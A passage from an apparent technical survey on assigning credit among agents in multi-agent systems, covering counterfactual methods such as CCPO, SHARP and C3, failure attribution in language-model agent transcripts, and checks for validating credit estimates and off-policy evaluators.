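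Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, train a Thinker that writes reasoning and a Solver that reads it and gives the answer. Their method, CCPO, removes the Thinker by asking the Solver to answer from the question alone. The Thinker's credit is the reward with its reasoning minus the reward without it. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so the Solver instead gets a mixture of the team's reward and its solo reward.

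Subtracting the solo reward doesn't bias the Thinker's training, because that reward doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote in the run. CCPO beat the shared reward on the MATH500 mathematics benchmark for all four models in the main comparison, by 1 to 2.2 percentage points. Results elsewhere were mixed, and on a smaller benchmark one model scored 45.0% with CCPO and 57.5% with the shared reward. CCPO also used more evaluations than the shared reward did in this comparison.

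*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, in which a planner hands subtasks to workers. To credit a worker, SHARP masks that worker's part of a run, keeps the other agents and their interactions, and subtracts the resulting reward from the original one. The paper gives the full Shapley formula and calls this difference an approximation to it, but removing a worker once from the full team gives a difference reward. SHARP's credit is therefore not a Shapley value unless each worker adds the same amount to every possible team.

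The planner's credit is even further from a Shapley value. It is proportional to the average of the workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero, so this term doesn't penalize a planner for assigning a worker that makes the answer worse. SHARP averaged 32.6 across four benchmarks, compared with 30.8 for a similar method that gave all agents the shared reward. SHARP also rewards valid use of tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its credit.

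*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes C3, which compares an agent's message with alternatives rather than removing the agent. It goes back to the point just before the agent wrote the message, samples several messages the agent could have written, and lets the later agents finish the run after each. A message's credit is its average final reward minus the average for the alternatives.

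The three approaches give different answers even for one action in one run. Suppose robot 1 lifted, robot 2 followed, and the team received a reward of 10.

| How the comparison treats robot 1 and robot 2 | Average reward in the comparison | Robot 1's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 waits and robot 2's recorded lift stays (as in SHARP) | 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Robot 1 waits and robot 2 responds (as in CCPO) | 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
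| Robot 1 chooses again and robot 2 responds (as in C3) | 4.5 | 8 − 4.5 = 3.5 |

C3 starts from 8 instead of 10 because it also averages over robot 2's responses to the recorded lift.

Chen and colleagues describe the offset caused by removing an agent as a bias. It is a bias when judging whether one message was better than another the agent might have written, but removal is the right comparison for deciding whether to keep the agent.

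### When a rerun is exact

C3 gives the right credit on average if the record contains everything that affects the rest of the run. Chen and colleagues require the system to log tool results, stored memory and the choice of who acts next. The system may redraw random events instead of logging them, but this adds noise. If the run depends on something the system can't restore, such as a website that has since changed, C3 is no longer guaranteed to give the right credit on average.

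Their experiments also compare a learned critic with rerunning. They trained a critic on completed runs from 400 points in a two-agent mathematics team, then used it to rank alternative messages at new points. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.29 with a reference based on 16 reruns per message. C3, with four reruns per message, reached 0.69, and a second set of 16 reruns reached 0.73. Training the critic on four times as much data did not close the gap. This is discouraging for anyone who has only a log, because they can train a critic but cannot rerun the team.

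Reruns become less informative when an agent's choice barely affects the outcome. Chen and colleagues split the reruns of the first agent's messages into two halves and compared the message rankings from each half. The correlation between the rankings was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. In the chain of ten, the first agent only restates the problem, and differences between its messages hardly changed the final reward. By their formula, each half would need about 65 reruns per message instead of 2 to reach a correlation of 0.5.

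C3 did well in its own paper's training tests but poorly in the COSAC paper's. When answers were limited to 512 tokens (pieces of text), Chen and colleagues' two-agent team scored 82.8% on MATH500 with C3 and 74.5% with the shared reward. With a 2,048-token limit, the team scored 89.5% with C3, but the untrained model already scored 88.5%. Deshmukh and colleagues found C3 slower than the shared reward. With ten agents, C3 had a loss of 0.273, compared with 0.102 for COSAC.

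Different budgets explain much of the disagreement. With two agents, Chen and colleagues use eight rewards per problem by continuing each of two plans four times, so the same runs provide credit for both agents. A longer chain must divide its reruns among more agents, and with five agents, eight rewards are too few to try two alternatives for each. Deshmukh and colleagues also count every extra reward evaluation against C3's budget, which leaves it fewer training updates.

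### Tracing one action's effect through a team

COSAC and C3 estimate averages over possible continuations. Someone investigating a particular failure may instead want to know how a different action would have changed that run, and through which agents the effect would have passed.

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) studies this question with a simulated sepsis patient. An AI system recommends treatments, and a clinician can override them. A different recommendation might have saved the patient because it was a better treatment, or because the clinician would have overridden it.

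The agent-specific effect measures how much of the effect of changing the AI's recommendation passes through the clinician. It uses three versions of the run. The first is the run as it happened. In the second, the AI makes an alternative recommendation and everyone responds naturally. In the third, the AI's actions stay as recorded, but the clinician acts as in the second version. The agent-specific effect is the outcome of the third version minus the recorded outcome. In one setting where the clinician mostly trusted the AI, among the alternative recommendations that would very probably have changed the outcome, close to 40% would have done so largely through the clinician.

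*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides an action's total effect into the part that passes through later agents and the part that passes through the environment. Suppose the two robots both waited in one run and earned a reward of 0, but robot 2 would have lifted if robot 1 had. Robot 1's lifting would then have raised the reward by 10. If robot 2 lifts while robot 1 still waits, the team earns 4, which is the part of the effect that passes through robot 2.

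Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that the total effect always equals the effect through the agents minus a reverse effect. Here, the reverse effect is the change in reward when both robots lift and then robot 1's lift is taken away while robot 2's is kept. The reward falls from 10 to 4, a change of −6. The effect through the agents is 4, so the total effect is 4 − (−6) = 10. Adding what robot 1's lift earns while robot 2 still waits would not give this total, because that is only 2.

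They then divide the agents' part among the agents by Shapley value, where a coalition is the set of agents that respond to the changed action. They divide the environment's part among later states by how much knowing what would have happened in each state reduces uncertainty about that part.

In one failed treatment, a different decision by the clinician would have given the treatment an 82% chance of success. Later decisions by the clinician and the AI account for 45.6% of the effect of changing that decision, and changes in the patient's condition account for the other 54.4%. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted the AI's responses should bear 73.5% of the blame for the action, which excludes the part of the effect that passes through the AI's decisions.

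These percentages are less certain than they look because, like the earlier answers about a single episode, they depend on an assumption about the randomness. The researchers assume noise monotonicity, which means that the possible outcomes have a known order and a higher value of the hidden noise never gives an outcome lower in that order. Any task can be modelled this way, so data cannot refute the assumption. It resembles the choice of interval order in the earlier example with four outcomes. The 2023 paper reports that using the wrong order sometimes caused large errors in a simulated game where the answers could be checked.

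### Finding the responsible agent in a transcript

The least demanding approach is to give a language model the transcript of a failed run and ask which agent was responsible. This requires neither access to the agents' policies nor reruns, so it works on any readable log.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the Who&When benchmark to test this. It has 184 failures from 127 teams of language models. A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If a failure has several decisive mistakes, the correct answer is the earliest one.

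The definition also lets the later steps change "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, it would make the first mistake the cause of failure in almost any solvable task, even if the team would have recovered from it. In practice, three experts spent a total of 84 hours reading the transcripts and choosing the most serious mistakes. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. The labels are therefore expert judgements, not the results of rerunning the teams with the mistake corrected.

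In 2025, the best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the exact step was right 14.2% of the time. Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report these results for models that simply received a prompt:

| Model | Automatically built teams: agent and step | Hand-built team: agent and step |
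|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% and 51% | 57% and 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% and 52% | 68% and 36% |
| Sonnet 5 | 57% and 43% | 68% and 29% |
| Opus 4.8 | 62% and 46% | 79% and 39% |
| Opus 5 | 67% and 51% | 82% and 36% |

Transcripts from the hand-built team average 29 steps, compared with 9 for the others, which helps explain the lower step accuracy. The percentages for that team are all multiples of 1/28, so its test set probably had 28 runs, too few for small differences between models to mean much.

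In one test in *DeFA* (2026), a model that read the transcript step by step found the exact step at fault in 27% of the Who&When runs and came within three steps in 61%. An answer within three steps may be enough to show a developer where to look, but it isn't enough to assign blame, since the neighbouring step often belongs to a different agent.

Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to find the decisive step from the internal activations of small open models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the probe was right in 48% of the runs from automatically built teams, while the model's own answers when prompted were right in 11% to 14%. The researchers conclude that the models' activations contain information about the failure that is missing from their answers. But only the probes were trained on labelled examples, so part of the gap may come from learning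 how this benchmark's experts assign labels.

The inserted errors in Who&When Pro, the larger benchmark described earlier, are better evidence of what caused a failure than an expert's reading. They may still differ from the errors agents make on their own, and a single rerun can be misleading because a team that normally succeeds 80% of the time will fail about one run in five even after a harmless change. According to *DeFA*, some of the benchmark's runs have more than one acceptable answer.

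A more complete record makes the task easier. Many transcripts include only what the agents wrote and omit what they were given to read. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5% on another benchmark, TraceElephant, when the record also included the agents' inputs and the context of the run.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out faults in the software that runs the agents and in the test that grades their work before asking which agent caused a failure. If a broken tool ruined a correct action, or a faulty test rejected a correct answer, no agent is to blame.

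## Testing the estimates

An ordinary log does not include the agents' true contributions, so estimates cannot be checked against known answers as they can in a benchmark with inserted errors. Several checks can still show that an estimate is wrong, and the easiest need only the log, but none can prove an estimate right.

### Holding out whole joint actions

To test a model, the analyst should hide every row of some joint action, or every match of some line-up, fit the model to the rest and see how well it predicts the hidden rows. This tests the model on the kind of prediction that credit depends on, which is for teams and joint actions that are rare or missing in the log. The usual test, which hides rows at random, is too easy because most hidden rows have copies among the visible ones. On the StarCraft log in which nine in ten rows repeat an earlier row, a model could do well just by memorising.

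In the two-robot example, suppose the log has equal numbers of all four joint actions and the reward noise has a standard deviation of 3. If the analyst hides rows at random, the additive model's predictions for them are off by 1, so its mean squared error is about 10, compared with 9 from noise alone. If the analyst instead hides every row in which both robots lift, the remaining rewards of 2, 4 and 0 give effects of 2 and 4. The model then predicts 6 instead of 10, and its mean squared error on the hidden rows is about 25. Hiding any other joint action also produces an error of 4, the size of the joint bonus.

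The hidden teams should resemble those the credit calculation needs. Yan and colleagues' simulated teams all had three members, for example, so hiding some of them couldn't show how well the models predict pairs. If a log contains several team sizes, hiding the smallest size is a more relevant test for Shapley values. In tasks with many steps, all steps of an episode should stay on the same side of the split, since neighbouring steps are often nearly identical.

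A model that fails this test should not be used to divide credit. Passing is weaker evidence, because a model can predict well without showing what each agent contributed, as in the example of the cameras that cover rooms.

### Adding a fake agent and a copy

An analyst can test an estimator by adding a fake agent to the recorded data, with coin flips as its actions. Flips generated after the log was recorded cannot have affected any reward, so the fake agent's contribution is known to be zero, and the estimator should report that value, as the null-player axiom requires. The fake agent has to be in the data when the model is fitted, because otherwise the test cannot show whether the model wrongly assigns it credit.

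With 400 coin-flip rows and the same noise, the additive regression gives the fake agent an effect of zero on average, with a standard error of about 0.3. Repeating the test with a hundred fake agents shows the range of credit that chance alone can produce. A real agent whose credit falls within that range may be contributing nothing.

A fake that usually copies a teammate is harder to reject. Suppose it takes the same action as robot 1 in 90% of the rows. The average reward is 5.6 when the fake lifts and 2.4 when it waits, so comparing the averages gives it a contribution of 3.2. A regression that includes robot 1's action gives it about zero. Some methods fail even the easier test by design. For example, the mixture of equal shares and Shapley values that Ding and colleagues use would give a fake third robot 1.67 of the reward of 10.

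The analyst can also copy a real agent's column under a new name. The two columns are identical, so any difference between their credits comes from the estimator. Some penalties assign all the credit to one copy, and they could do the same to two real agents who act alike. Adding the copy also shouldn't change the other agents' credit, and the pair's total should equal the agent's credit before copying. Ridge regression fails this last check slightly. With λ = 20 and 400 coin-flip rows, it shrinks robot 2's effect from 6 to 5 without the copy, but robot 2 and its copy get a total of 5.45, because splitting an effect between two coefficients lowers the penalty.

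### Resampling whole episodes

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the original log many times with replacement and repeating the whole calculation on each new log. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (2021) proposes drawing whole episodes rather than single steps. Steps in the same episode share conditions, so they carry less information than the same number of independent steps.

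Suppose a log has 100 episodes of 20 steps, and some condition that lasts a whole episode, such as a slippery floor, shifts all its rewards by an amount with a standard deviation of 3. Resampling whole episodes gives the correct standard error for the average reward, 0.3, while resampling single steps would give only 0.07. In sport, the unit to resample would be the match.

The share of resamples in which one agent ranks above another is a useful measure of how stable their ranking is. In the earlier regression, where robot 2's effect exceeds robot 1's by 2, robot 2 ranks first in about 98% of resamples if the robots act alike 90% of the time, but in only about 75% if they act alike 99% of the time.

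*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) notes that these intervals have no guarantee in a log of limited size. They have worked well in practice, but they are least reliable when an estimate depends on very few episodes. Any single episode is missing from about 37% of resamples, so credit that depends on one episode will vary widely between resamples.

The bootstrap also measures only sampling noise. If the robots always act alike, ridge regression gives them equal effects in every resample. The interval for the difference between their effects then has zero width, even though the log contains no information about that difference.

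### Refitting under other assumptions

Next, the analyst should repeat the estimate with much weaker and much stronger penalties, and with each definition of an agent's absence that the logged data can support. Ideally, the analyst should choose these alternatives before seeing any results.

Rerunning with new random seeds is not a substitute for varying the settings. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) studied ten algorithms that train single agents from fixed datasets. In 92% of algorithm-dataset pairs, results varied more between settings than between seeds. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were similar, but an analyst without a simulator can't easily tell which settings those are.

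Only comparisons that hold in every refit are worth reporting as findings. When both robots lift, the contributions of robots 1 and 2 are 6 and 8 if absence means waiting, 5 and 8 if it means leaving the warehouse, and 3 and 4 if it means flipping a coin again. Robot 2 contributes more in all three cases, but by different amounts. If each robot is instead replaced by one that acts like its teammate, both contributions are 0, so the ranking doesn't hold when deciding which robot to swap.

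A ranking can stay the same across every refit and still be wrong. For example, if the log doesn't record how hard each shift was, all the refits have the same bias.

### Comparing with exact credit in a simulator

An analyst can test an estimator using a simulator of a similar but smaller task. The analyst records a log from a simulated team of three or four agents, with coverage about as poor as in the real log, and gives the estimator only that log. The analyst then runs every coalition in the simulator to get the exact Shapley values and compares the estimates with them. Deshmukh and colleagues also tested COSAC on teams with known credit. The comparison should include an equal split of credit, because it can score surprisingly well.

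Running every coalition soon becomes too expensive. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, needed about two hours to compute exact Shapley values for a single step with 20 agents. They propose a cheaper measure called Agent Importance, which averages an agent's difference reward over all T steps of the evaluation episodes:

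Importance of agent i = (1/T) Σ (rₜ − rₜ⁻ⁱ)

Here rₜ is the team reward at step t, and rₜ⁻ⁱ is the reward if agent i does nothing at that step while the others take the same actions. The method copies the simulator once per agent and runs one step in each copy, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of agents.

Mahjoub and colleagues compared Agent Importance with exact Shapley values in two games with four agents each. In one, agents gather food, which may take several of them to collect. In the other, robots deliver shelves in a warehouse. Both games also have individual rewards, which the researchers hid from the agents. For every agent, the correlations among Agent Importance, Shapley values and individual rewards were at least 0.98. In another test, three food-gatherers had fixed skill levels of 1, 2 and 3, and Agent Importance ranked them in the correct order.

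This is good evidence that Agent Importance works in such games, but the correlations are weaker evidence than they look. They are calculated separately for each agent, so a measure that always gave one agent double its Shapley value would still have a correlation of 1. Comparing how the agents are ranked is a better test, and the Shapley rankings matched those from the hidden rewards somewhat more consistently than the Agent Importance rankings did. Like any difference reward, Agent Importance also gives no credit for duplicated work.

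Agent Importance also counts only the reward at the step when an agent acts, so it misses the action's effect on later rewards. In one StarCraft-like battle, the best plan requires some soldiers to die early, and Mahjoub and colleagues observe that these soldiers cannot contribute to later rewards. The soldiers' low importance scores therefore don't reflect what their deaths achieved.

In *Rollout-based Shapley Values for Explainable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ruggeri, Emanuelsson and colleagues include later rewards in each agent's credit. To credit agent i in a given state, they draw a random coalition without it and simulate the rest of the episode twice, once with only the coalition active and once with agent i active too. Both simulations use the same random seed, so that chance events affect them in the same way as far as possible. The credit is the difference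 in reward between the two simulations, averaged over M coalitions.

| Agents | Exact Shapley values: simulated episodes per state | Rollout-based, M = 4: simulated episodes per state | Agent Importance: simulated steps per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 80 | 11 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 160 | 21 |

The counts include one run of each simulation, which is enough when the task has no randomness. Sampling doesn't reduce the number of runs with three agents, but it reduces it enormously with twenty.

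Ruggeri and colleagues compared their estimates with exact values in a game with three predators and one prey, over 1,000 episodes. Their estimates were closer to the exact values than those of SQDDPG's learned critic for every M from 1 to 4, and they improved as M grew. The critic's estimates were only slightly better than random numbers between 0 and 1. Part of the gap arises because the critic discounts later rewards and the exact values don't, but the result is still a strong reason to check a learned critic's estimates before relying on them.

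They also averaged the values over whole episodes and compared them with simple indicators, such as each predator's share of the catches. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions. All the similarities were above 0.997. However, cosine similarity can be high even when the estimates are inaccurate. An equal split of 5 and 5, for example, has a similarity of 0.98 to the robots' true values of 4 and 6. The most convincing result was for three mobile-network antennas serving 4, 8 and 16 users, where the similarity was 0.9997 and an equal split would have reached only 0.88.

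The method requires a simulator that can restart from any state. Where no such simulator exists, Ruggeri and colleagues suggest learning a model of the environment, but that model would also need validation.

### Why a better-trained team is weak evidence

Most papers on credit assignment test their credit estimates by training a team with them and reporting the team's score. But that score can rise for several reasons other than accurate credit. The Overcooked chefs, for example, trained well on rewards that didn't measure each chef's contribution.

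Subtracting a baseline, as the aristocrat utility does, can speed up training by reducing noise, even if the resulting numbers are useless for comparing agents.

Performance gains sometimes come from something other than noise reduction. Several papers had reported large gains for single agents from baselines that depend on the agent's own action as well as the state. In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) measured the noise and found that these learned baselines reduced it no more than ordinary ones did in common benchmarks. They read the published code and traced the gains to small implementation choices that differed from the methods described in the papers.

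A low score is equally hard to interpret. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compares three ways to assign credit within a team of language models. With approximate Shapley credit, the team ranked the right answer first 35% of the time, less often than with the simpler methods. The paper attributes this partly to noise from sampling only a few orders of agents, so the result isn't evidence against exact Shapley values.

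Weak baselines are a particular problem in research on fixed logs. In *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL*, Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues (2024) trained simple methods on the datasets from earlier papers, including the papers that introduced OMAR and CFCQL. The simple methods matched or beat the best published result on 35 of 47 datasets. For tasks with discrete actions, such as StarCraft, these methods were imitation and a version of CQL in which each agent learns separately from the team reward, neither of which divides credit among the agents. The count uses the better baseline on each dataset, which favours the baselines somewhat, but the results still give little reason to attribute high scores to good credit assignment.

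Formanek and colleagues also found that five leading papers used nearly the same name, multi-agent CQL, for markedly different algorithms. In one StarCraft battle, a QMIX-based version of CQL outperformed imitation after 25,000 training steps but did worse than it after 50,000. Someone with only a log, and no simulator, couldn't tell which stopping point was better.

The choice of dataset can also decide the result of a comparison. In a separate study of datasets, Formanek and colleagues surveyed 13 papers. Most of the papers generated their own data, and only three reported how much the returns varied. Formanek and colleagues then built five StarCraft datasets with the same average return but different spreads. Teams trained on data with a moderate spread did best. In another task, two datasets with nearly the same average and spread gave clearly different results because the distributions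 of their returns had different shapes.

Tuning adds further uncertainty. Omi and colleagues found that careful tuning reversed the order of two well-known algorithms across 49 datasets. They also drew random sets of 10 from their 57 continuous-control datasets, and about a quarter of these sets had a different winner from the overall one. Both findings concern single agents, but research on teams has the same weaknesses and fewer shared datasets. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) points out that tuning separately for each dataset is over-optimistic when nobody can test policies in the environment.

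A fairer experiment would keep the algorithm, data and tuning budget fixed and change only the credits. One useful control is to shuffle the credits among the agents at each step, which keeps their total and spread but removes the link between each agent's credit and what it did. If the team trains just as well with shuffled credits, the gain didn't come from crediting the right agents.

### Choosing an off-policy evaluator

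When credit comes from off-policy evaluation, the analyst has to choose an estimator and its settings, and different choices can give very different values. In a one-step task, the analyst can check predictions against the rewards in held-out rows, but in a longer task no row contains the long-run value of a policy that never ran. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which analysts tune training algorithms using evaluators whose own settings also need tuning.

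A tempting solution is to check each value function against the next step. Its prediction should equal the reward plus its prediction for the next state, so one could choose the function with the smallest squared gaps on hidden rows. This favours the wrong function when outcomes are random, because

average squared gap = squared error in the average target + variance of the target

and the variance depends on the function being tested.

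Suppose an aisle is equally likely to be clear or blocked, and the team earns 20 if it is clear and 0 if it is blocked. The true values are 10 at the start, 20 for a clear aisle and 0 for a blocked one. A false function gives 10, 15 and 5 for the same three states.

| | Squared gap at the start | Squared gap after seeing the aisle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| False values | 25 | 25 | 50 |

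The false function scores better, even though it estimates the effect of a clear aisle at half its true size. A robot that clears aisles would therefore get half the credit it deserves.

Liu and colleagues' method, LSTD-Tournament, multiplies each gap by another candidate's prediction for the same state and action instead of squaring it, then averages over the rows. For the true function, the random gaps cancel and every such average is zero. For the false function, the gaps after seeing the aisle are −5 when it is clear and +5 when it is blocked. Multiplying them by the true values of 20 and 0 gives an average of −50 over those rows, which shows that the function is wrong. The method chooses the candidate whose worst average is closest to zero.

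One test used a simulated hopping robot, with 3,200 recorded steps and 15 candidates. Some rival methods did better in particular versions of the task but failed badly when the robot's true environment changed. Most methods became less accurate as coverage got worse.

*Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) instead multiplies the gaps by differences between candidates and subtracts a penalty that allows for the possibility that no candidate is exactly right. The table shows the average error in a policy's estimated value after each method chose a candidate.

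| Method of choosing | Hopping robot | Hopping robot, poor coverage | Four simulated robots (share of the range of true values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise differences | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.60 |
| LSTD-Tournament, basic version | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.59 |
| Squared gaps | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.73 |

Both newer methods clearly beat squared gaps, but poor coverage roughly tripled the error of the best method. In the last column, even the best choices were off by about 60% of the gap between the best and worst policies. One agent's contribution is often much smaller than that gap, so errors this large could easily hide it. A selection method can also do no better than the best candidate available to it.

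Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) train several models of the environment on the log, run the policy in each and use the median return as the estimate. For a simulated running robot, the average error was 120, compared with 470 for fitted Q evaluation. That comparison covers only the cases in which their own check found the models well calibrated, and the data had unusually broad coverage.

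They also tested whether offline scores could be used to pick good settings for existing algorithms. The scores had a strong and statistically significant correlation with true returns in 18 of 28 tasks. On the ten tasks where they compared several methods, their method achieved such a correlation on six, fitted Q evaluation on four, and importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator on one each. Wide disagreement among the models is a useful sign that there is too little data, but even the best of these scores often ranks the settings poorly.

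A log that mixes several known policies allows a more direct check. The analyst can hold out every episode from one policy, estimate that policy's value from the remaining episodes, and compare the estimate with the policy's average recorded return. The check is most relevant when the held-out policy differs from the others about as much as the team's policy would with one agent absent.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

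| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents who always appear together get equal credit | The penalty chose a split that the log cannot identify | Report one figure for the pair |
| Shares change sign with the penalty | Agents rarely act separately, or the model has too many terms | Remove pair terms, or find rows in which the agents differ |
| Errors are small on random rows but large on hidden joint actions | The model memorised rows or lacks a joint effect | Add terms that the log can identify |
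| A fake agent gets credit | The method ignores teammates or shares part of the reward equally | Include every agent, or change the method |
| Intervals are implausibly narrow | The analyst resampled rows, or the penalty fixed the answer | Resample episodes and vary the penalty |
| A strong agent gets low credit | It was given harder tasks | Compare agents within each level of difficulty |
| The ranking depends on the meaning of absence | Each meaning answers a different question | Choose the one that matches the decision |
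| Off-policy estimates disagree widely | Few rows resemble the team being evaluated | Change fewer agents or steps, and report the range |
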